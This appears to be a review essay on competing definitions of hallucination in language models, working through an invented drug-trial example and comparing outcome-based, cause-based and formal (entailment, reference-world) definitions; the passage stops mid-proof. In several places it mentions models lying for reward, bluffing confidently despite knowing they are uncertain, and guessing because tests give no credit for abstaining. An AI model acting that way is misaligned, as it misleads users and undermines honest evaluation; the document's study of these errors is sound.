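# What counts as a hallucination: the dispute over unsupported claims and reasoning errors in language models

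## The errors in dispute and the two ways of defining hallucination

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are usually said to hallucinate when they write something fluent and confident that is false or that their sources don't support. Researchers readily agree that an invented court case or journal article is a hallucination. They disagree about other errors, such as when a model reverses a comparison, presents a small finding as a general law, or copies an old figure from a document that a search returned. Some count all of these as hallucinations, while others reserve the word for errors that arise in a particular way and attribute the rest to bad reasoning or bad data.

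An invented example shows where they disagree. A user gives a model this sentence from a medical report and asks about drug X:

> In a 12-week trial of 80 adults with mild asthma at one clinic, drug X reduced night-time symptoms by 18% compared with placebo.

Here are seven things the model might write.

- (A) "A second study has confirmed the result." There is no second study.
- (B) "Drug X reduced night-time symptoms by 38%."
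- (C) "Placebo reduced symptoms compared with drug X."
- (D) "Drug X relieves asthma."
- (E) "Drug X reduced night-time symptoms by 25%." The system had fetched an outdated report on the drug, and 25% is the figure in that report.
- (F) "Symptoms fell by 18%, so about 14 of the 80 were cured."
- (G) "Asthma is a disease of the airways." This is true, but it is not in the sentence the user supplied.

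Output C is a relation error because it includes the drug, the placebo and the symptoms but reverses the comparison. Output D is an overgeneralization, a claim broader than its evidence. It omits that the study covered 80 adults with mild disease at a single clinic over twelve weeks, and it replaces "night-time symptoms" with "asthma". D contains no invented study or number, which fits the account of overgeneralization in *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test set for hallucination detectors. *SHAM-Bench* describes overgeneralizations as errors that change the strength, scope or certainty of a claim, often without fabricating a fact.

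The arithmetic in F is correct, since 18% of 80 is 14.4, but the inference is bad because the 18% is the size of a fall in symptoms relative to placebo, which doesn't measure how many people recovered. Some of the 80 were presumably taking the placebo anyway. F is a reasoning failure because the model drew a wrong conclusion from information it had.

### How a model produces text, and what retrieval adds

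A language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual kind of model as predicting the next token from the tokens before it. Given the trial sentence and the opening words "Drug X reduced night-time symptoms by", the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

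The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model processes very large amounts of data, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it.

A likely continuation is often true, but not always. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a mathematical paper, illustrates this with a tool that suggests words as a person types. After "tuna", the tool does well to offer both "sandwich" and "salad". A model writing an account of someone's lunch has to choose one, and even a highly probable choice may not be what the person ate.

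The same thing happens with rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of an open-source model that was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and science, but the *International AI Safety Report* still lists false information among the failings of current systems.

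In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system searches the web or a private collection for documents that look relevant to the user's question, adds them to the model's input and has the model answer from them. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, RAG does not change the model's weights, and answering from retrieved sources also makes it safer for the system to decline when it finds no evidence.

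Retrieval helps most with facts that are stated in some document. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, credit it with substantial reductions in hallucination, but point out that a model can misinterpret the right document and that search helps little when the model has to infer the answer. In the asthma example, the right sentence is in the model's input from the start, but the model could still produce outputs C, D and F. Retrieval caused the error in output E, because the search returned the wrong report and the model correctly copied the figure from it.

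### Faithfulness and factuality

An output can be judged wrong by either of two standards. Faithfulness is agreement with the source the model was given, and factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) recommend keeping the terms apart in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. The distinction needed spelling out because some earlier work had treated the source itself as "the facts", which makes the two terms mean the same thing.

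Outputs E and G show why the distinction is useful. G is factual but, on a strict reading, not faithful, because the trial sentence doesn't mention airways. E is faithful to the fetched report but wrong about what the trial found. E also shows that faithfulness depends on which text counts as the source, because its figure of 25% is not faithful to the sentence the user supplied.

Liu and colleagues give an example of the same kind. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarization might well call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

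### How the word spread

Ji and colleagues trace the first appearance of "hallucination" to work in computer vision by Baker and Kanade, where it described something useful. A program sharpened a blurred picture by filling in detail that the picture lacked. In work on text, the word came to mean a fault.

An early use of the term was in machine translation, where *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and showed that many common designs of translation system would produce them. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes cases in which a misspelling or a changed capital letter in the input causes a hallucination, and rarer cases in which the input has not been altered at all. Translation researchers have largely kept to this narrow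 sense, which covers only the most extreme errors. By that standard B and C would pass as ordinary mistranslations, because they are badly wrong but still recognisably about the trial.

Researchers studying summarization loosened the requirement. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, even if it stayed close to the topic. They took 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four from computer systems and one by BBC journalists. Three trained annotators judged every summary, and more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations.

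Maynez and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations they found into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document. For example, one system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor but did not say he was a former mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in the document, such as the name "Nigel" for a politician whom the article calls Zac. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false.

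The remainder were true, which is awkward for the definition. One journalist's summary dated the London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article, so by the definition the journalist had hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues called such cases factual hallucinations and were willing to accept them when they improved the summary. They did not count paraphrase, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucination. Whether an inferred claim is a hallucination therefore depends on whether the inference is valid. If the conclusion in F had followed from the trial sentence, F would not have been a hallucination.

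Two years later, Ji and colleagues surveyed text generation and gave what they called the most inclusive and standard definition of hallucination: output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They kept the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but defined them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. Their example is a summary that adds that China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials, when the source does not mention China.

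This version became the standard one, though it sorts some errors differently from the version it replaced. Output B contradicts the trial sentence, so it is intrinsic for Ji and colleagues. For Maynez and colleagues, it looks more like "Nigel", a term from outside the document, and so extrinsic. Output D is intrinsic under the 2020 definition because it misrepresents material from the source, but extrinsic under the 2022 definition because it contradicts nothing there. Figures for the two kinds from different papers are not comparable unless the papers use the same definitions.

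Both versions assume a source. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone has none, and as people began to use models this way, facts about the world replaced the source as the standard. Zhang and colleagues argue that the definition has "considerably expanded", and they count as hallucination content that conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text, or with established knowledge. They note that research now concentrates on the last.

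*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support, a definition typical of recent surveys. Some definitions are broader. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word's use from unfaithfulness to a source, through false statements about the world, to output that conflicts with instructions or with logic, and finds no consensus on where the definition should stop. If conflict with logic counts, an error like F could count as a hallucination regardless of what source the model had.

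### Outcome definitions and cause definitions

Hallucination can be defined by outcome or by cause. Under an outcome definition, an output is a hallucination if its content is unsupported, false or misleading, whatever step in the system produced it. A cause definition includes only errors that arise in a particular way, such as from guessing where knowledge is missing.

In *Why Knowing Your LLM Hallucinated Is Not Enough*, an article for software developers, Myakala (2026) gives an outcome definition and calls it "operational". The definition covers unsupported claims and misleading content that come from "incorrect retrieval, generation, or logical inference". Myakala acknowledges that other researchers may see overgeneralization and relation errors as reasoning problems instead.

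If hallucination includes "misleading" statements, a true statement can count as one. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives an example from a computer-written basketball report, which says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and then that Isaiah Thomas scored 15. Thomas did score 15, but he played for the other team. Reiter would count the statement about Thomas as a hallucination because most readers will wrongly conclude that he played for the Grizzlies.

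On the other side, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort errors by the mechanism behind them. They keep "hallucination" as a broad, loosely defined term and call one subset "confabulations". These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's chance choices. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and answers correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, under identical instructions.

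Farquhar and colleagues set three other things apart from confabulation, even where the symptom looks similar: consistent errors that a model picked up from bad training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. Lumping all these together as hallucination, they write, is unhelpful. (Other authors use "confabulation" differently. Kim and colleagues apply it to questions that a model gets wrong however one rephrases them, which would exclude the sotorasib case.)

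The two approaches classify C, D, E and F differently. All four are hallucinations under an outcome definition that uses the trial as its standard. A cause definition, such as the one Farquhar and colleagues' distinctions suggest, groups C, D and F with failures of reasoning or generalization, at least if the model makes these errors systematically. It groups E with errors from bad data, though here the bad data came from a search rather than from training.

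Nearly everyone would call Output A a hallucination, since an invented study is the kind of thing they mean by the word. Output B is harder to classify. Under an outcome definition, the trial sentence and the figure of 38% are enough to decide. Under a cause definition, we also need to know how the model produced the figure. If repeated runs give 38%, then 27%, then 81%, the number is arbitrary and B is a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. If every run gives 38%, the cause is more systematic, and B may belong with the disputed cases.

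People who all judge by outcome still disagree about G. The labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which compare a model's answer to a question with a reference answer, state that correct details missing from the reference are not hallucinations. The rules for image descriptions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) generally do count new factual information as a hallucination if the image cannot confirm it. An annotator would mark "This is a beach in Thailand" under a picture of a generic tropical beach, whether or not the photographer was in Thailand, but would accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in view. G is not a hallucination under the first set of rules. If the second set were applied to text, G would be a hallucination unless the annotator treated the nature of asthma as something any reader of the trial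 sentence could fill in.

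## Arguments for defining hallucination by outcome or by cause

Myakala's outcome definition grew out of a complaint that developers learn almost nothing from logging "hallucinated: true" when a model gets something wrong. Myakala gives three examples that would all receive this label. In the first, a model dates Einstein's Nobel Prize to 1925 instead of 1921. In the second, it reports 78% efficacy from a drug trial whose paper gave 38%. In the third, it claims that a treatment is "universally effective across all patient populations", when one small study in one demographic group had promising results.

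The claim about the treatment is an overgeneralization. Myakala admits that "nothing was made up, exactly", but the claim still counts as a hallucination under the definition. Myakala grants that separating hallucinations from reasoning problems makes sense in research, but adds that "it makes no difference from a practical point of view."

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, go further and count every error a model makes as a hallucination, including biased answers and failures of common sense. Their reasons differ from Myakala's. No definition is generally accepted, so a conclusion that holds under one may not hold under another. Most taxonomies also sort errors by how they look to people, and Orgad and colleagues, who study the computations inside models, doubt that errors divide the same way there. Starting from all errors lets them look for the divisions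 instead of assuming them. They found some, since error detectors they trained on one task failed on tasks that call for a different skill.

Most people who judge by outcome don't go this far. Zhang and colleagues treat bias, ambiguity and incompleteness as problems separate from hallucination. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers "The capital of a European country", the answer is useless, but by their definition it isn't a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reserves the word for plausible falsehoods and states that not all errors qualify. An outcome definition still needs a rule about which bad outcomes count, and authors have chosen different rules.

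In a blog post about their work, Farquhar and colleagues complain that "hallucination" has come to cover "almost every kind of being wrong", and they see no reason to expect all these errors to share one mechanism. They think confabulations (by which they mean arbitrary wrong answers), learned misconceptions, lies and reasoning failures each need their own solution. Their detection method, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, is meant only for confabulations.

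A cause definition need not exclude bad reasoning, however. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, offers one for scientific uses of generative AI, with three conditions:

- The output misrepresents its subject, on the usual interpretation of outputs of that kind.
- The misrepresentation is unintended, unlike the deliberate simplifications in many scientific models.
- The error comes from the model's own generation of the output, and the model did not inherit it from its training data or its input.

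In the asthma example, these conditions rule out output E, the figure of 25% that the model copied from an outdated report. They seem to include the reversed comparison (C), the claim that "Drug X relieves asthma" (D) and the bad inference about cures (F), because the model started from a correct sentence and introduced the error itself. Under Farquhar and colleagues' distinctions, however, C, D and F are reasoning failures. Liu and colleagues, who define hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world, also exclude errors that can occur even when that internal model is accurate. Defining hallucination by cause therefore doesn't settle the disputed cases unless the definition also specifies which causes count.

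### Does the cause matter to the reader?

One argument for judging by outcome is that a bad claim misleads its reader whether the model guessed, reasoned badly or copied the claim from an unreliable website. A man with severe asthma who reads "Drug X relieves asthma" may ask his doctor for a drug that its trial tested only on people with mild asthma.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, because readers get no warning to check them. An opening such as "I am not sure but maybe" would give that warning.

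A critic might reply that some errors do more harm than others. Myakala agrees, and considers a clinical summary that denies a treatment's proven effect much worse than a historical overview that gets a date wrong by one year. But the difference in harm depends on what the output says and who relies on it, not on the mechanism that produced the error.

A better reply is that the argument makes the term too broad. If misleading the reader is enough, then "hallucination" covers every way a text can be wrong, including deliberate deception, outdated web pages and misprints in a source. Orgad and colleagues could accept that consequence, since they already count every error as a hallucination. Anyone who wants a narrower outcome definition needs a further reason for excluding some errors.

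The argument is strongest when the goal is to measure how often a system gives people bad information. It would then be odd to leave out D because the model reached it by reasoning.

### Can anyone tell what the cause was?

Applying a cause definition requires information that people rarely have. In output B, the model may have guessed the figure of 38%, garbled the right number or drawn on some other trial in its training data, and the output looks the same in each case.

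Rathkopf accepts that neural networks are opaque and that nobody can trace a hallucination to a particular operation inside one. The definition requires only that the error did not come from the data, but even this requires some knowledge of what the data contained. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty in *HalluLens*, where they define hallucination as inconsistency with a model's training data or its input. To test for it, they write questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on that text.

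Repeated runs can supply some of the missing evidence. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times. They treated the model as having the knowledge if the right answer appeared every time, and as lacking it if the right answer never appeared. They then changed the prompt. One model had correctly answered "pentahedron" when asked to name a solid with five flat faces, but it wrote "pentagon" when the prompt called for "entirely factual and precise" answers, an error that a model that had never learned the word might also have made.

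In this procedure, Simhi and colleagues leave out questions that a model gets right only some of the time, because the cause of an error on those questions is harder to establish.

How an error is classified can also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues reword each question, vary the instructions and sampling settings, and call an error a confabulation if every version produces a confident wrong answer. With about ten variants, 36% of the errors were confabulations. The share fell to 4% when they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", mostly because the model then expressed uncertainty on those questions. Kim and colleagues describe their labels as diagnostics, not fixed properties of the model, and say that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge.

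So a cause definition is usable, but applying it requires running the model on the same question many times. An annotator with only one answer and one source document can't apply it with any confidence.

Evidence that a model had the relevant knowledge also doesn't settle whether its error is a hallucination. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes errors that appear partway through a chain of reasoning, when the model has the right fact available but the context leads it to write something false. The paper calls these "context-sensitive factual hallucinations", though "reasoning failures" would be just as fair a name.

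*HalluGuard* (2026) divides hallucinations into "data-driven" and "reasoning-driven" ones and states that few are purely one or the other. That may well be true, but the paper counts each error under only one class, so its counts can't show how common mixtures are.

### Different remedies, and a tension in Myakala's essay

The best reason to care about the cause of an error is that it affects whether a repair works. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts to request factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors where the model had the relevant knowledge, depending on the model, the questions and the original prompt, but never more than 3.2% where the model lacked it.

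Some of that gap comes from how they chose the questions, since a model counts as having the knowledge only if it has already answered correctly six times under another prompt. Even so, rewording a prompt, though easy, is almost useless when the model doesn't have the answer.

Knowing the presumed cause of an error doesn't guarantee a fix, though. If confabulations in Kim and colleagues' sense come from missing knowledge, supplying that knowledge should fix them. Methods that supplied knowledge worked better on confabulations than the other methods tested, but they corrected only about 20% of those detected. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain the fact the model lacked.

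Myakala agrees that different errors need different remedies, and in fact this is the main point of the essay. Developers spend weeks improving retrieval and find that their hallucination rate barely moves, because retrieval helps with some errors and does almost nothing for others. Myakala therefore proposes eight types:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Temporal confusion | The date is wrong |
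| Numerical distortion | The figure is wrong |
| Entity substitution | The claim names the wrong person or thing |
| Source blending | Facts from separate sources combine into a false statement |
| Confident fabrication | The model invents something, such as a citation |
| Relation error | The relation between things is wrong, such as a reversed cause and effect |
| Negation flip | "Did" becomes "did not", or the reverse |
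| Overgeneralization | The claim is broader than its evidence |

Myakala explains that each type had to have its own remedy because otherwise "the distinction was not worth making". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the boundary between hallucination and reasoning makes no practical difference. If relation errors and overgeneralizations need different treatment from invented citations, a developer has a practical reason to separate them, and could do so by calling the first two reasoning problems.

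Labeling errors by type removes much of the tension. Myakala could answer that the name of the top category is the only label that doesn't matter. A developer who sees "overgeneralization" next to output D knows what kind of error to look for, whether the heading above it is "hallucination" or "reasoning error". Kim and colleagues also keep "hallucination" as a cover term and divide it into subtypes. This answer fails when someone publishes only a total, because the total depends on which errors were counted as hallucinations, and readers can't subtract the ones they would have excluded.

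A harder problem is that Myakala's types describe outputs. For the Einstein error, the proposed tool reports "temporal_confusion", the correct year and the position of the wrong one. This describes the error more exactly but doesn't explain what caused it, although Myakala calls it "a root cause, not just a flag".

Outputs B and E both give a wrong figure for the trial, so both are numerical distortions, but their causes differ. In B the model had the right sentence and wrote the wrong number, while in E the search returned an outdated report. Myakala's remedy for numerical distortion is to extract the figures and verify them, which would catch the error in B but miss the one in E if the tool checked the figure against the outdated report. To fix E, a developer has to know that retrieval failed, and classifying the error as a numerical distortion doesn't provide that information.

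Myakala is also least specific about overgeneralization, one of the two types whose status is in dispute, and names remedies that fail but none that works. Better retrieval doesn't help, and Myakala argues that checking against the source doesn't either, because the source contains the narrow claim that the model broadened. That argument applies only to checks that look for matching facts. D would fail an entailment check, which tests whether a claim must be true if the source is true, because the trial was so narrow.

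### Does a word for every error explain anything?

Myakala compares a bare report of hallucination to a doctor who writes "patient is sick" and calls it a diagnosis. The comparison fits Orgad and colleagues' definition even better, since under it "the model hallucinated" means only that the model made an error. With a definition this broad, a hallucination rate for mathematics can be the same as the error rate. *HalluGuard*, for example, attributes 1,946 of 1,985 wrong outputs on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, to faulty reasoning and counts them all as hallucinations.

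The usual defence of a broad definition is that a label used to count errors doesn't have to explain them. A stronger defence is that some explanations apply to the whole broad class. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* links errors in general to the difficulty of telling valid statements from invalid ones. It also argues that wrong answers persist because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Changing how tests are scored might reduce several kinds of error at once, without anyone having to sort them first.

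The same paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, names narrower causes when it discusses particular mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, one. The paper attributes V3's mistake to a poor model for the task, and it attributes wrong birthdays to facts that follow no pattern a model could learn. It calls both hallucinations, but looking up facts would help only with the birthdays, and spelling words out would help only with counting letters. The broad term is compatible with an explanation of why models make errors at all, but explaining a particular error requires naming a narrower cause.

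### Unsupported claims and false claims

Myakala's definition refers to unsupported and misleading claims, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* refers to falsehoods. This is roughly the difference between faithfulness and factuality, and it matters for outputs D and G.

G, the remark that asthma is a disease of the airways, is true but unsupported. D is also unsupported, and the trial sentence leaves open whether it is true. If larger trials later found that drug X helps nearly everyone with asthma, D would turn out to be true, but the sentence the model was given would support it no better than before. A checker that tests only for falsehoods would then accept D, while one that tests only for support would reject both D and G.

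Bang and colleagues use two examples to distinguish hallucination from factual error. In the first, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The Games did take place in Paris, but Bang and colleagues count the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the source. In the second, a user asks a model whose training data ended in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. By the end of 2024 this was false, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data.

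Other authors also define hallucination by whether a source supports the response. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) reports a definition by Dziri and colleagues under which a response is a hallucination if it can't be fully verified against its source, even if parts of it are true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test but treats reliable content in general as the source. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination because they want a "clear and actionable standard". They acknowledge that many people would exempt harmless cases, such as a proposed idea for a research paper.

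Philosophers draw a related distinction between true claims and justified ones. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models may generalize reliably from their data but have no access to the reasons that make their knowledge well founded. If hallucination meant lacking this kind of justification, nearly everything a model writes would count as a hallucination. Support from a source is a less demanding standard, and a reader can check it.

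Rejecting D while accepting G requires a test that looks beyond truth or support alone. Readers will take D as a finding of the trial and give it the trial's authority. G reads as background, and few readers would think the trial had established it. A rule against unsupported claims that appear to be based on the source would reject D, even if D later proved true, and accept G. However, annotators would have to judge how a reader will interpret each sentence.

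Cause definitions also depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose a model guesses the trial's result at random and happens to write the correct figure, 18%. The mechanism is the same as in an arbitrary wrong answer, but Farquhar and colleagues would not call it a confabulation, because they require the claim to be wrong as well as arbitrary. Rathkopf also requires a misrepresentation. Both definitions require a bad outcome and add a condition about its cause, so the two camps largely disagree about whether to add that condition.

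### Would a different word help?

Some critics would rather drop the word "hallucination". Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, summarizes their reasons: hallucinations are false perceptions and language models perceive nothing, using the term attributes human qualities to software, and it makes errors sound like an amusing quirk. Ji and colleagues had defended the comparison because hallucinated text seems grounded in something real, much as a hallucination feels like a real perception. Several writers prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. Gunkel and Coghlan, whose reply Osler also reports, point out that using this word attributes human qualities to the model too. Rathkopf suspects that insisting on any replacement would be "futile". A new word would not settle which outputs count. If a model is indifferent to truth,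 that is so even when it is right, so "bullshit" doesn't separate good outputs from bad ones. "Confabulation" already has conflicting senses in Farquhar and colleagues' work and in Kim and colleagues'. "Fabrication" would exclude output D, in which the model invents no study or figure, but anyone who chose the word for that reason would already have decided that overgeneralization doesn't count.

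## Formal definitions and which errors they include

Formal definitions leave less room than verbal ones for argument about outputs like D and F, because anyone can apply a formal definition to an output and see whether it counts as a hallucination. The result does not always match the paper's own description of hallucination in prose.

### Hallucination as a failure of entailment

Kees van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, approaches the problem through logic. The article concerns programs that turn data into text, and it treats hallucination together with omission. Both can be defined by entailment. In outline:

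- An output hallucinates if its source does not entail it.
- An output omits something if it does not entail its source.

"Drug X reduced night-time symptoms in a trial" follows from the source sentence about the trial but leaves out who the patients were and how large the effect was, so it contains an omission but no hallucination. Nearly every summary leaves out information, and this is a fault only when the task was to report everything.

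Overgeneralizations fail the test for hallucination because they are logically stronger than the evidence for them. For example, "Drug X works in everyone with asthma" is stronger than "Drug X works in adults with mild asthma". If the wider claim is true, the narrower one must be true too. But the narrower claim doesn't entail the wider one, because it could be true even if the drug did nothing for children or for severe cases. Output D ("Drug X relieves asthma") widens the trial's finding in this way. It also omits the 18% and the twelve weeks.

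This assumes that D is about people with asthma in general. But D contains no "all" or "every", so logic can't determine whether it means that or only that the drug has eased some symptoms in some patients. The trial sentence comes close to entailing the second reading.

Output C, the reversed comparison, fails because it contradicts the trial sentence. Output F fails because symptoms could fall by 18% without any patient being cured. The test compares F's conclusion with the source, regardless of how the model reached it, so a model that reasoned badly but still reached a conclusion that follows from the source would pass. This is therefore an outcome definition, and it includes a reasoning failure whenever the conclusion lacks support.

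On a strict reading, output G ("Asthma is a disease of the airways") fails too. An evaluator who wants to accept it can add background knowledge, such as a medical textbook, to the trial sentence and check whether the two together entail G. But the more background the evaluator adds, the closer the test comes to measuring factuality instead of faithfulness.

Output E causes a different problem, because it agrees with the outdated report but not with the trial sentence. If both documents count as the source, the source contradicts itself, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Nothing the model wrote would then be a hallucination, not even the invented second study in output A, so someone has to decide which document takes precedence.

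### Hallucination as conflict with a reference world

Liu and colleagues make that decision an explicit part of their definition. It has five components:

- The reference world, W, is the standard of truth. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules about which combinations can occur. For a summary, W might be a single article, and for a program that operates a website, it might be the page's code.
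- The view, V, picks out the part of W that is relevant to the input and that the model is supposed to have access to.
- The conflict policy, P, states which source wins when sources disagree.
- C(y) is the set of separate factual claims that a user can observe in the output y.
- The truth function gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates if and only if at least one claim in C(y) comes out false.

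One of their examples concerns Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system retrieves an encyclopedia entry explaining that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people.

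Here W consists of the retrieved entry and general world knowledge, with a rule that retrieved documents are correct. The entry is in the model's input, and P gives it priority over what the model learned in training. Two of the output's three claims, that the capital is Freedstadt and that Freedstadt lies on the eastern coast, are false, which makes the answer a hallucination. The third claim, a population figure, gets the value unknown because W contains no population for the fictional country.

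If the model had written only that Freedonia has two million people, the answer would not have been a hallucination under this rule, even though the model made the number up.

#### Claims that come out unknown

The gap matters because Liu and colleagues present their definition as a template that covers the earlier ones, including those based on faithfulness to a source. If W contains only the source, an extrinsic hallucination (in the standard sense, one that the source neither supports nor contradicts) is unknown, so the rule doesn't count it as a hallucination. The rule excludes even output A, because the trial sentence doesn't mention a second study but doesn't rule one out either.

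An evaluator can fix this in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to enlarge W. If W contains the whole medical literature, the second study is missing from it, so A counts as false. But D may still be unknown, because perhaps nobody has tested the drug in a wider group.

Another repair is to declare the source complete. Liu and colleagues include a rule in their news summary example that the article is a complete and authoritative description of the events. An evaluator could then treat any event the article leaves out as one that didn't happen. That would catch invented events, but it would also count the BBC journalist's correct date for the London mayoral election as false. It wouldn't catch D, which is a claim about the drug, not about an event in the trial.

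The best repair for D is to change how the evaluator extracts claims. D reads as a finding of the trial, so C(y) could include "The trial found that drug X relieves asthma", which is false. Liu and colleagues leave claim extraction to whoever designs the test, and they concede that unknown claims may need separate rules.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by several of the same researchers, has such a rule. It tests models in small simulated rooms, in chess and on records of work at a computer's command line, where a program can generate the correct answers. Some questions can't be answered from what the model has seen, and the right response is to say so. Of the 529 command-line questions, 107 test for "uncertainty overclaim", a definite answer given without enough evidence. *HalluWorld* treats this as a type of hallucination, although the formal rule covers only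 false claims.

#### Bad inference

Liu and colleagues separate hallucinations from planning errors, in which a model has the right picture of the world but chooses a poor action. In one example, an agent has to click "Submit" on a payment page with only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. If it tries to click a Submit button, it hallucinates, because its action implies that the button exists. If it sees both buttons correctly but clicks "Cancel" out of poor judgment, it makes a planning error.

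The definition does cover reasoning failures. In their chess example, a model states that White can capture Black's queen in one move when a pawn is in the way. Even if the model was given the position of every piece and knows the rules, it still has to work out from them whether the capture is possible, and a wrong conclusion produces a false claim.

*HalluWorld* includes many such cases. Its causal questions ask what will happen after an action in a room with fire, floods or pressure plates, or after one or two moves in chess. In the simulated rooms, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about things directly visible to it and on 25.3% of the causal questions. Liu and colleagues report both figures as hallucination rates. Another 104 of the command-line questions test whether a model attributes an event to the wrong cause, which is a relation error.

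Output F is harder to classify. The trial sentence doesn't give the number of patients cured, so "about 14 of the 80 were cured" is unknown. But the word "so" in F adds a second claim, that the cures follow from the 18%. An evaluator who extracts that claim will find it false. If the evaluator extracts only the number, F falls outside the definition because the number is unknown, like the population of Freedonia, and not because the error is one of reasoning.

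The exclusion of what Liu and colleagues call incentive errors is less secure. In these errors, a model may know that it is uncertain but answers confidently because training or a prompt pushed it to. In prose, Liu and colleagues define hallucination by its cause, an inaccurate internal model, but their formula depends only on the claims and the reference world. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, another of their examples, the claim is false whether the model believed it or was bluffing. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements.

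#### Their answers to other views

Some researchers see hallucination mainly as a failure of calibration, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Liu and colleagues reply with the example of an agent whose representation of a web page lacks the page's Submit button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may say that it doesn't know how to finish the task, but the task still fails. This failure is a good reason to want better world models. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, however, an agent that abstains in this way isn't hallucinating, so the example supports abstention as a remedy for hallucination itself.

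They argue that retrieval won't fully solve the problem because it works by changing the view, V, which doesn't help with a question such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

A third objection is that summarizers, question-answering systems and agents need different engineering, so nobody needs a shared definition. Liu and colleagues respond that a shared framework explains why a remedy works in one setting but not another. For example, a model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about the world because the two tests use different reference worlds. This is their most convincing reply, and it doesn't depend on the rule about false claims. Stating W, V and P makes a hallucination rate easier to interpret, even if the rate also counts unknown claims.

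### Hallucination as a special case of error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* formally divides plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and its theorem holds for any such division. It defines hallucinations as the errors that contain a plausible falsehood.

The central idea is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training data and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can take this test. It labels a response valid if it gives that response a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

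> error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − (number of valid responses ÷ number of errors) − δ

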